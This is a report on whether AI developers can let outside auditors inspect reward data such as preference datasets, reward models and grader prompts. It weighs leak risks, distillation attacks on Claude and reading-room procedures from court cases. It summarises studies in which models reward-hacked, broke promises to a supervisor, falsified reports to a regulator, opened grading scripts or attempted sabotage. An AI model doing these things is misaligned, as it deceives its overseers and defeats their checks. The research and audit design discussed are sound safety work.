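The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made the most systematic attempt to rate these risks. Its report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), presents an Access–Risk Matrix, which rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of threat. RUSI's taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed, some from leading AI companies. Google funded the project.

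A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism of the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps but isn't the main mechanism, and a low rating means its contribution is indirect or limited. Three rows of the matrix matter most for reward data.

| Threat | Queries to the model | Reading the model's internals | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
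| Model theft | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | High |
| Manipulation of the model | Not applicable | Not applicable | Medium |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | Low |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | High |

Model theft here means acquiring a working copy of the model, while capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar one. A company could cite the high rating for reconstruction to refuse an audit, but the matrix supports a refusal less than that rating suggests.

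Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, not conclusive, and expect others to revise them. They treat training data as one category, so everything from pre-training text to preference datasets gets the same rating. In the note explaining the high rating, they describe methodology, pipelines and alignment techniques as the blueprint. A file of recorded preferences reveals little of this process knowledge, which is mostly concentrated. By the taskforce's definition, a preference dataset would probably deserve a medium rating for reconstruction, since a competitor can obtain similar data elsewhere.

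The matrix has no entry for reward models. But a reward model is a set of weights, and one built from the company's own language model belongs with that model's internals, which the taskforce rates high for theft.

The evidence behind the reconstruction rating is thin. The main example is a former Google employee whom American prosecutors charged with stealing information about the company's supercomputing data centres. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that the known details do not show whether the theft led anyone to replicate a model. The case also involved an insider rather than an outside auditor, and the material was not reward data.

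A closer precedent for accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA model. Meta distributed it to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The recipients were not auditors, and Meta's controls were weak. But the case shows how quickly a valuable file can spread once a company hands out copies, and the same could happen to a reward model.

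### What rivals can take from the public product

Competitors can learn from a model that anyone can query, even without a leak. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and training their own models on the results.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the developer sought, according to Anthropic |
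|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading against rubrics, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, control of a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning by giving it rubric-based grading tasks. If so, DeepSeek obtained a scoring system through ordinary queries, without Anthropic's own rubrics or reward models. It may not have needed them, since Claude's judgements already reflect much of what Anthropic rewarded.

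DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude are negligible for training a language model, according to Interconnects. Interconnects suggests that DeepSeek was testing rubrics, and says Claude is extremely unlikely to have scored a live RL run because the queries came from so many scattered accounts. Anthropic's report therefore shows that a competitor can use a public model as a grader, but not that one has done so on a large scale.

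Anthropic says it identified the developers with high confidence from internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and that other companies corroborated some of the findings. It has published few of the underlying records. It also has an interest in the conclusion, since it uses the episode to argue for limits on sales of advanced chips to China. But the reported volumes are plausible, and Interconnects does not dispute them, though it doubts how much the campaigns mattered.

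OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek a year earlier. Accounts of the complaint differ, but both describe DeepSeek as using OpenAI's interface from outside the company. According to Hurel and colleagues, OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large-scale automated querying, and alleged abuse of its public interface but no illegal access. Interconnects describes a more serious accusation, that DeepSeek jailbroke the interface to obtain the models' reasoning, which OpenAI does not normally show.

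Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens in the larger campaigns against Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be several thousand times as much text as the chatbot's preference dataset, which has 30 million words, or about 40 million tokens. According to Interconnects, this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training but probably was not a crucial factor in the Chinese models' abilities. It adds that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand.

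Querying Claude also gives a competitor computing power, which stolen reward data cannot, because Anthropic's hardware generates each answer. A competitor with a leaked reward model has to generate every answer on its own chips, and for a Chinese developer short of chips that is the harder constraint. The public product is also always up to date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

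Companies can block some distillation. Anthropic describes systems that detect suspicious patterns of queries, stricter checks on new accounts, and work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training. If such defences improve, leaked reward data will become relatively more valuable. For now, a single reseller can run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and according to Interconnects, distillation is almost impossible to stop altogether.

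Several companies do hide their models' full reasoning from the public, partly to stop others from training on it. Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the steps that might lie behind a finished answer. An auditor who receives scored training episodes, as three of the teams in Anthropic's auditing game did, may get the actual reasoning. The game's 10,000 or so episodes would amount to 100 to 250 million tokens if each were as long as the exchanges above. That is about 1% of the 20 billion tokens in one fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. But researchers have improved models' reasoning with small, well-chosen datasets, so this material deserves closer protection than preference records do.

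### What preference data costs, and the open substitutes

A competitor can buy preference data without breaking any rules. As of 2026, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. A preference from a leading language model costs less than one cent. At these prices, the chatbot's 100,000 entries would cost $100,000 to $1 million from human labellers and under $1,000 from a model.

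Buying preference data takes time as well as money. A smaller contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000 and typically delivers data over six weeks, and Lambert says that buyers often have to discard much of the early batches. Buyers of mathematical or coding data have to book weeks ahead. He thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model. A competitor with a leaked dataset would avoid the wait and the discarded batches, but it would lose the on-policy match (responses drawn from its own model) that makes fresh data worth buying.

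Preference data also seems to be a modest share of post-training costs. In Interconnects' *the state of post training 2025*, Lambert guesses that Meta spent $10–20 million on post-training Llama 2, which used 1.4 million preference pairs, and more than $50 million on Llama 3.1. He thinks Llama 3.1 used a similar amount of preference data, so most of the increase must have come from other costs, such as a post-training team of about 200 people.

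Other kinds of human data cost more. ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that leading developers spend more on high-quality human data for post-training than on computing. The post stresses expert work and questions with verifiable answers. It cites a report that Scale AI, a labelling company, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected more than double that in 2025. These figures weaken any claim that reward data is cheap in general, and they suggest that a competitor would gain most from expert-written tasks with reliable ways to check the answers.

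Free substitutes exist for much of the rest. According to Lambert, the largest recent open collections of human preferences are HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, which NVIDIA released for training its Nemotron models. He adds that no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Researchers have also released UltraFeedback, a large dataset of preferences generated by language models, and new teams often use published reward models.

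A competitor may not need a dedicated reward model. Lambert notes that developers train the leading language models extensively to judge answers, so few teams need to train their own judge unless the task depends on private information. Published training recipes have made little use of specialised open judges such as Prometheus 2. Methods for writing rubrics are also public. With one published prompt, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for any science question, gives the important ones up to 5 points, and subtracts 1 or 2 points for common mistakes.

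Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as protection against competitors, although academic studies find preferences from models roughly as useful as human ones. He considers human preferences noisy but largely free of systematic bias, whereas a model's preferences are consistent but share the model's own slant. That slant can spread through everything that a model trained on them learns. The companies may well know something that the published studies miss, since outsiders cannot compare an open dataset or reward model with the private ones.

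### How much a leak from an audit would add

A leaked preference dataset the size of the chatbot's would save a serious competitor at most a few months and perhaps a million dollars. The real saving is probably lower because of the mismatch between models. The copying objection is stronger for a much larger set, such as Llama 2's 1.4 million pairs, where the labelling alone would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million at Lambert's prices. In both cases the competitor would need the data in bulk, so a company can remove most of the risk by preventing auditors from copying it out.

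The danger of leaking a reward model depends on which language model the company built it from. If the company used a public language model, a leak would mainly give a competitor a cheap substitute for human judges. A commercial language model could score the 1.6 million answers in the earlier example for less than $16,000, though its scores wouldn't be based on the developer's own data on human preferences. If the company used its own unreleased language model, a leak could give away most of that model, so the company has good reason to keep the file under its control. Neither case justifies preventing auditors from sending test answers to the reward model.

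A leaked grader prompt would give competitors little. They can write a similar prompt in an afternoon and test it with any leading model, though their version would lack any weights and exceptions the developer found through failed runs.

The objection is strongest for a reward model made from an unreleased language model, and next strongest for expert-written rubrics and tasks with scoring code. These rubrics and tasks are expensive and work with any model, and the open substitutes are weakest at the frontier, where even leading models cannot yet write or check the answers reliably. Still, an auditor looking for bad incentives can learn a lot from a sample, and a few hundred examples out of many thousands give a competitor little. Refusal rubrics, which a safety auditor is likely to ask for first, have less commercial value than most. According to Anthropic, models that competitors build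 through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so those competitors would have little use for rubrics that help reproduce them.

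## Whether leaked reward criteria would help people or models get round them

Leaked reward criteria would help people evade a model's safeguards only a little. They could do more harm if they reached the training data of later models, and a leaked list of known weaknesses would be worse than either. The objection that leaks would aid evasion combines three claims: users who read the criteria would find jailbreaks more easily, outsiders would write content to score well with a grader, and later models would learn the criteria and pursue the score instead of the intended behaviour.

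### Whether the criteria make jailbreaks easier

Suppose the health chatbot's developer has a refusal rubric for questions about prescription drugs. It awards 4 points for declining to help someone get a drug without a prescription and 2 for suggesting a pharmacist, and it subtracts 3 for declining an ordinary question about side effects. Someone who reads this rubric learns which requests the developer wants the model to refuse and which to answer, but not how to write a jailbreak that gets around the refusals.

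Cryptographers have long distrusted safeguards that depend on a secret design. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Its main algorithms are public, and people trust them largely because researchers have attacked them for decades without success. By the same reasoning, a refusal policy that works only while nobody has read it is already weak, and an auditor should find that out.

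The principle applies only partly to language models, because a model's refusals are learned and imperfect. The developer trains the model on examples and hopes that it will treat new requests the same way. The model will still fail to refuse some requests that it should, and the developer does not know which. A model also has no equivalent of a cipher's key, which the owner can replace within minutes of a leak. Changing a model's refusals usually requires further training. Hiding the criteria is therefore a reasonable extra precaution, since it may slow an attacker down a little.

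Keeping the criteria secret probably does not delay attackers for long. Anyone can put questions to the public chatbot and see which ones it declines, and the RUSI taskforce considers such queries a main route to jailbreaks. Developers' published behaviour documents already describe much of what their models should refuse. A leaked rubric would add the point values, but the finished chatbot does not use them when it answers. They influenced it during training, and its weak spots are where that training failed.

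The taskforce's advice seems inconsistent. Hurel and colleagues rate the jailbreak risk from training data as low, yet their table of security measures recommends restricting access to the components of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RL with a reward model trained on people's preferences). The low rating may not cover refusal rubrics, since the only example given with it is finding ways round privacy protections. An auditor therefore can't cite the rating as proof that rubrics are harmless.

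Hurel and colleagues do not explain the restriction either. They list it next to advice to keep fine-tuning inside an isolated environment, so they may have been worried that outsiders could alter the reward model and use it to train refusals away. An auditor who can only read the material could not do this. Even if they were also worried about outsiders reading it, a company can restrict access, as they recommend, and still allow a supervised inspection.

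A reward model trained to score refusals needs more protection than a written rubric, because someone who obtained the file could test it in private, where the company could not see or block the attempts. What they learned might not apply to the chatbot, which is a different network, but the possibility that it would is another reason to let auditors query the reward model only on the company's machines.

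### Content written to please a grader

The claim about tailored content is most convincing for systems that rank what outsiders produce. If publishers had known how heavily Facebook's formula once weighted emoji reactions, they could have written posts to provoke those reactions. Search companies keep parts of their ranking methods secret for similar reasons. But a grader in post-training scores the model's own answers, so most people who read a leaked grader prompt would have nothing to tailor.

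Labelling workers are an exception, because they are paid to write sample answers. If a developer uses a grader to accept or reject their work, a worker who knows what the grader tends to reward can write answers that pass without being good. The developer should guard against this with spot checks by people. Hiding the criteria from an auditor would not help, since workers usually need the rubric to do the job.

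Leaked reward criteria are a more realistic problem for chatbots that search the web. Post-training may teach such a chatbot to prefer sources with certain features, and the owner of a website that sells supplements would like to know which ones. The owner can already learn a good deal by asking the chatbot health questions and looking at the pages it cites, but a leaked rubric would make this quicker. The chatbot's developer can therefore fairly ask an auditor not to publish the exact features. It has no comparable reason to hide them from the auditor, who may notice that the rubric rewards signs of reliability that any website could fake.

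### What models learn from text about reward hacking

The third claim is that the company's future models could learn a leaked grader prompt from their pre-training text. A model that knows the prompt may still behave well, but if it also tends to aim at the score, the leak gives it a more precise target.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether text alone can encourage reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request. They had a language model write two large sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In one set, Claude always hacks its rewards when it can, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the other, Claude never does so, and the environments are completely secure. Neither set contained an example of a hack.

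The researchers then continued pre-training several models on one set or the other, using 149.9 million tokens of the first or 92.3 million of the second, three times over. They tested the models on tasks that invited mild cheating, such as writing a positive review of a phone from its specifications. Another model judged whether each answer cheated, for instance by exaggerating the phone's features. These were the rates of reward hacking in the two most capable models:

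| Model | No added documents | Documents in which Claude hacks | Documents in which Claude never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in a series of test models | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The pattern was less consistent in other models. The first set did not increase hacking in model L, and the second did not reduce it in the smallest model, which struggled even to stay on task.

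Documents about hacking also made the models reason more often about maximising reward, raising the rate from 0.5% to 7.3% in XL and from 0.1% to 4.5% in Haiku. Documents in which Claude never hacks also raised the rate slightly, to 2.2% in XL, perhaps because some of them explained that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward.

Hu and colleagues also gave the Haiku models coding puzzles along with the grading code, which had a flaw that its comments pointed out. After light further training that rewarded only the format of answers, the model trained on added documents about hacking tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without those documents. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero, but milder effects, such as a slight increase in ordinary reward hacking, sometimes remained.

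Another result suggests that a tendency to seek reward can remain after its visible signs disappear. The researchers took models that showed little sign of seeking reward after fine-tuning and trained them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them hacked more, but those earlier trained on the documents about Claude hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

Hu and colleagues call this work preliminary and see no immediate safety concern for current models, partly because they concentrated the documents at the end of pre-training to strengthen the effect. The documents also described Claude's character and the general state of its training environments, whereas a leaked rubric would describe what one particular grader rewards.

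### What happens when a model learns its grader's preferences

A later study comes closer to the case of a leaked rubric. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI on "reward-seeking", the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is hard to observe directly because a model that aims to do what the developer wants and one that aims only for a high score behave identically when the grader rewards what the developer wants.

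The researchers therefore gave the models beliefs that put the grader and the developer in conflict:

1. They wrote about 4,600 documents, roughly 10 million tokens, in which an OpenAI grader prefers one way of writing Python code, and the same amount in which OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite way.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
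4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

The measure is the rate in the first copy minus the rate in the second. A large positive number means the model follows the grader when the two disagree. The researchers needed the conflict because a simpler test had misled them. When its documents described only one party's taste, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

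The researchers first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, it pointed slightly more to the grader than to the user for the version trained to please the user. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible but also favours their method.

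The method was then applied to four stages of a training run for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run used RL to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later stages followed the grader's taste in coding style more than the early ones did. The models' behavior in conflicts between other parties, such as the user and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to all documents.

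A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other swapped the two. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
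|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

Nearly all of the 78-point difference came from the documents in which the grader rewards honesty, which reduced the late model's promise-breaking. Before it saw any documents, the late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the difference does not show that reading about a careless grader made it less honest. At the early stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

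The results on coding style are better evidence that leaked criteria could steer a model. Højmark and colleagues tested two open models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their coding rewards. On one feature of style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for the trained version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The same kind of training raised the gap in Kimi K2.5 only from 2 to 15 points. Text about the grader's preferences can strongly influence a model that a developer has already trained to seek a high score.

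The researchers acknowledge that the study has limits. The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check. Since the o3 models had no safety training, the study does not show how a released product would respond.

### How much a leak would add

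Neither study imitates a leak. The ten-line health prompt is about 100 tokens long, so it would take 100,000 copies to match the 10 million tokens that Højmark and colleagues used for each preference. The researchers also left out the ordinary text that others mix in to stop a model from bringing up an implanted fact everywhere. Even so, the models often failed to recall the facts in some tasks. In normal pre-training, a leaked prompt would be a tiny part of the training data, although articles and arguments about a famous leak would repeat its contents.

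Models also learn about their graders without any leak. RL repeatedly scores a model against the criteria, so a model that has received thousands of low scores for recommending doctors can learn to avoid it without reading line 8 of the health prompt. According to Højmark and colleagues, the o3 models searched for or opened the grading scripts in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Anthropic found signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of being graded, even when neither the prompt nor the model's notes mentioned grading. A developer who wants to keep criteria from a model first has to keep them out of the files the model can open during training.

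The harm also depends on how far the criteria differ from the behaviour the developer intended. A model that optimises for a good health rubric will mostly give good health advice, at least while it expects to be scored. Line 8 is dangerous because it rewards something the developer did not want. An auditor who finds it lets the developer correct it before another model learns it by either route. If the developer refuses the audit, the line stays out of future training text but remains in the grader.

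### Keeping reward material out of training text

The third claim therefore supports the rule that whoever handles reward material must keep it out of text used to train future models. Under this rule, auditors should not post excerpts online, store working notes in public repositories, or paste grader prompts into a chatbot whose provider may train on conversations. A confidentiality agreement that mentions only competitors could miss the chatbot case.

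A developer can keep some leaked reward data out of its models' pre-training data, because it chooses that data and can search it for copies of the original prompts and rubrics to delete. Creators of AI tests already put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find and remove them, and a company could mark its reward data in the same way. Searching for the string would not find a news article that paraphrases a leaked rubric, so the developer would have to look for such articles by subject.

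Some people would extend the rule to published research. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, cites the study by Hu and colleagues to argue that public descriptions of how AI might go wrong could make those outcomes more likely. The concern is reasonable, but the study only weakly supports so broad a rule. The effects it found needed a very large volume of text, and realistic post-training removed the worst of them. Hu and colleagues also released both sets of documents in full, including the one about a Claude that hacks, which suggests that they did not consider public copies very dangerous. A ban on describing faults in training would also defeat the purpose of an audit, since outsiders would not learn what the auditor found.

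A published finding need not teach later models much about getting round reward criteria. If a model reads that one health grader penalised referrals to a doctor and that the company corrected the fault, it still does not learn a rubric it could aim for.

### Lists of known weaknesses

A company's list of known weaknesses needs stricter handling than its reward criteria. The list shows where the developer has failed to get what the criteria describe, such as attack prompts that still work, exercises whose tests accept wrong answers, or requests that a refusal grader misjudges. An attacker with only a leaked rubric would still have to find these weaknesses. The RUSI taskforce draws a similar distinction, rating the jailbreak risk from evaluation results as medium, one step above training data, because the results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences.

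Such a list could also do more harm if it entered a model's training text, as Anthropic's auditing game suggested. Hubinger (2025) and co-authors at Anthropic and Redwood Research gave a pre-trained model knowledge of reward-hacking strategies, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on some of the coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to hack them, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code.

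This experiment combined knowledge of the hacks with training that rewarded them, so it does not show what the knowledge would do by itself. Hu and colleagues' coding puzzles suggest that the effect would be small in a model that has not learned to hack, since Haiku almost never exploited the flaw the comments pointed out. But developers now train models with far more RL, and some environments have flaws that nobody has noticed. A model that already knows the common flaws is likely to find the ones in such an environment sooner.

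An auditor may still need to see the list of known faults, because outside auditors exist to examine decisions such as continuing to use a grader the company knows is faulty. The company can reasonably insist that the list stay on its premises and that the auditor publish no entry until the fault is fixed, much as security researchers delay publishing a software flaw until the maker has repaired it. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreed disclosure procedures of this kind for jailbreaks. The agreement should set a deadline, because otherwise a company could keep a fault secret indefinitely by never repairing it.

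## Showing part of the material in a controlled room

A reading room is a controlled place or locked-down computer where auditors may look at material but not copy it. It suits secrets spread across many records, such as preference datasets, better than a short grader prompt. Courts, a British security centre and OpenAI have each tried a version of this. The accounts of these cases mostly describe inspectors who lacked time, tools or a complete set of material.

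### The procedure

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the health chatbot's training discouraged it from recommending doctors. The company should first give the auditor a list of all its reward data, with sizes and dates, so that the auditor can tell what any selection leaves out. The two then agree on a selection that could answer the question, such as the preference records on health and every grader prompt and rubric that scored health answers. There is a precedent in a copyright suit against Anthropic, where the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order re Inspection Data Protocol* (2025) required the inspection computer to hold a directory of the training data with short descriptions of its layout and format.

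For large datasets, the auditor should draw the sample at random, because the estimates below don't hold if the company picks the records. If 1% of the preference records favour an answer that wrongly leaves out the doctor, the chance that 300 random records include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For the same chance of finding a fault in 0.1% of records, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000, which at 750 words each is nearly four weeks of full-time reading.

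The company then puts a computer with no internet connection in the room and installs the auditor's software, which both sides should test before the visit. The auditor must also be able to use this computer to score new answers with the reward model and to run the grader prompt on the language model that used it in training.

Auditors usually leave their phones outside and are not allowed to photograph the screen. The agreement should also specify whether they may quote the material in their notes. For the ten-line health prompt, a sensible rule would let the auditor copy line 8 word for word but only describe the rest.

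During the session, the computer records which files the auditor opens and which commands they run. The company can use this log to investigate a suspected leak, and the auditor can use it to show what the company did or did not provide. The company can also learn from the log what the auditor suspects, so it should agree not to read the log until the audit ends unless it has evidence of a leak. Company staff in the room can learn the same thing by watching the auditor work. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having employees watch outside evaluators as they work, to prevent leaks of intellectual property.

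Finally, the company will want to read the auditor's notes before they leave the room and strike out anything secret, and it may be tempted to strike out too much. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*, a template for lawsuits that involve trade secrets, has useful rules against this. It lets a company mark only the specific passages that qualify for protection and forbids "mass, indiscriminate, or routinized" marking. If the other side objects and talks fail, the company must ask the judge to keep the protection, usually within 21 days of the objection, or lose it. The company must also persuade the judge that the passages qualify. An audit agreement could give the judge's role to an arbitrator.

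### What a limit on copying protects

A company can also cap the amount of data that leaves the room each day. Apollo Research recommends this for diffuse secrets, with all analysis done on computers the developer controls. The table shows how long it would take to copy out various kinds of reward data under two hypothetical limits, assuming four bytes per token of text.

| Material | Size | At 1 MB a day | At 20 KB a day |
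|---|---|---|---|
| One million preference records of 1,000 tokens | 4 GB | 4,000 days (11 years) | About 550 years |
| The health chatbot's 100,000 preference entries | 160 MB | 160 days | 22 years |
| A reward model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 14,000 days (38 years) | About 1,900 years |
| A 9 KB grader prompt | 9 KB | Under 1% of one day's allowance | Under half of one day's allowance |

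The looser limit protects the two largest items well, but not the chatbot's own dataset. Ordinary compression shrinks English text to about a third of its size, so an auditor who used the full allowance for 20 days could remove more than a third of the 100,000 entries. The limit is also higher than an honest auditor needs, since one megabyte is about 190,000 words, more than most people can read in a day. A researcher's 3,000 words of notes take up less than 20 KB, so the tighter limit would rarely be a problem, though charts and tables might need separate approval.

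Neither limit protects the grader prompt. It is only about 1,700 words long, so an auditor can memorise its main rules, and any limit that allows useful notes also allows enough text to copy out the prompt. The company can still reduce what an auditor could remember by showing only the graders relevant to the question.

### Apollo Research's ways to start small

No developer is likely to open its whole training run to a stranger on the first visit. Apollo Research, which intends to carry out such assessments itself, describes three kinds of outside scrutiny that a developer could introduce step by step:

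- In a checkpoint evaluation, the auditor tests versions of the model that the developer saved during training, without seeing any training data. The developer can run the auditor's tests itself and return the results, or let the auditor question the saved versions directly.
- In a data inspection, the auditor examines the training inputs themselves, starting with the fine-tuning datasets, the least sensitive of them.
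- In a process review, the developer shares a record of the decisions it made during training and what prompted them.

Checkpoint evaluations expose the least material. They can show that a half-trained model misbehaves on the auditor's tests, but not whether it misbehaved in training and earned a high score for it. The reward data would show that, and also how the fault arose. The cause matters because a single bad dataset is easier to fix than a pressure spread across hundreds of training environments, and Apollo Research worries that busy staff will tend to conclude that a fault has the easier cause.

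Apollo Research proposes two ways to limit the developer's risk in a first data inspection. One is for the two sides to find two checkpoints that are close together in training but behave very differently, and for the developer to share only the data from between them. Suppose the health chatbot recommended a doctor in 60% of test answers on Monday and in 20% on Thursday. The auditor would look at the prompts, graders and scored episodes from those three days, and would probably notice that someone had added line 8 to the grader prompt on Tuesday.

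This works well for sudden changes, but if the rate had fallen by half a point a day for months, no short slice would contain the cause. The method also requires someone to test the checkpoints first. Apollo Research and OpenAI did something similar when they compared four stages of one training run in their study of o3, so a developer can at least arrange such tests for a joint project.

The other way is to inspect an outdated run. The auditor can see more of it because its secrets have lost much of their value, and both sides learn how to do an inspection. The auditor will learn little about the current product if the company has since replaced the run's data and graders. If the company still uses them, the old run is more informative but also more sensitive.

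Process reviews deal with a different problem, the combined effect of staff interventions during training. If a model starts to cheat on its coding tasks, for example, staff might repair the faulty grader and restart from an earlier checkpoint, or add training data meant to overwrite the habit. Each response may be reasonable, but Apollo Research argues that a long series of them can train the model to look good on whatever staff are watching. If staff repeatedly respond to alarming private reasoning by training on examples of nicer reasoning, the result is hard to distinguish from scoring the reasoning directly.

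Apollo Research considers process reviews much easier than data inspections in terms of intellectual property, since a developer could redact the record before sharing it. That seems optimistic. A record of decisions is short and consists largely of secrets, such as why the company abandoned a dataset or which fix worked. It is also the developer's own account, and the auditor can't detect a missing entry without something to compare it with, such as the dates on the datasets. Apollo Research says that nobody yet knows how much intervention of this kind is acceptable. For a narrow question, though, a few entries might be enough. For example, the auditor would learn whether the company had considered line 8's effect on referrals by reading the entry that explains why someone added it.

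These are proposals published in July 2026, and Apollo Research does not report having tried either way of limiting a data inspection. It does answer the practical objection that outside scrutiny delays products, arguing that an inspection of training data can run alongside the training, whereas tests of the finished model hold up its release.

### Source-code rooms in American courts

Patent lawyers have worked under such restrictions for years, because a plaintiff who claims that a rival's software infringes a patent usually needs to read its code. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* summarises a typical 2013 dispute over the terms. The court required EPL's reviewers to read Apple's source code, and take notes, on an encrypted computer that Apple provided. It banned mobile phones and recording devices, and Apple promised to install a landline. EPL could not make electronic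 copies. It could ask for printed pages, but if Apple objected, EPL had to convince the court that it needed them.

The Northern District's template has an optional category for source code, which covers comments, revision histories and formulas that describe how software works. Scoring code fits that description, and a grader prompt arguably does too. Under the template, anyone who receives protected material may use it only for the lawsuit, and the restrictions cover summaries as well as copies.

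The restrictions can also stop an expert from doing the work properly. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, warns that lawyers often agree to terms without understanding their effect on the examination. In an audit of reward data, the people who will run the tests should therefore help negotiate the terms. A lawyer might not notice, for instance, that the computer in the room is too weak to run the reward model.

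### The inspections of OpenAI's training data

The copyright suits against OpenAI applied the same model to AI training data on a huge scale. The first agreement came in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the authors' suit. Futurism reports that the authors' representatives could see the data only in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, on a computer without internet access. They could take notes but could not bring in electronic devices or copy any of the data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge adopted the agreed terms.

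The *New York Times* and other newspapers, which sued in New York, had more difficulty. Both sides described the inspection in a joint letter to the court, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), and disagreed about nearly everything.

| Issue | The newspapers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| The late start | Negotiating the terms took months | The data was available from early June, and the final terms were much like the first offer |
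| Interruptions | Nearly a dozen in the first week | The newspapers' consultants overloaded the system with badly formed searches |
| Software | OpenAI refused some packages, delayed others and installed some incorrectly | It installed hundreds of tools, but some requests were irrelevant or named software that does not exist |
| Who should search | OpenAI should say which articles it used | It cannot easily identify them, but offered to run some searches |

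By 1 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on the inspection. They had found millions of the newspapers' articles and said they were far from finished. The letter does not establish who caused the interruptions, but both sides agree that the searches at least partly overcame them. A log available to both sides might have resolved what remained in dispute.

Two weeks later, on 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results on one of the two virtual machines (simulated computers running on OpenAI's hardware) that the company had given them. Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024) says the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers could no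 longer use them to show where their articles appeared in the training data.

*NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) reports that the newspapers' lawyers put the loss at a week's worth of search results and called it accidental, while eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* says they had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI disputed the claim, and by December the two sides were arguing over whether the data had been deleted or merely reformatted, according to *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined Discovery; Judge Denies Motion To Compel* (Mealey's, 2024). The loss was possible because the inspectors' work existed only on a machine that the inspected company maintained. An audit agreement can prevent this by requiring a sealed backup and notice from company engineers before they touch the machine.

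OpenAI told the court that the newspapers wanted access to several hundred terabytes of text, roughly 100,000 times the 4 GB of preference records in the earlier example. An auditor of reward data should therefore have fewer technical problems. However, the inspections covered pre-training data, and none of these accounts describes an outsider reading a reward model or a grader prompt.

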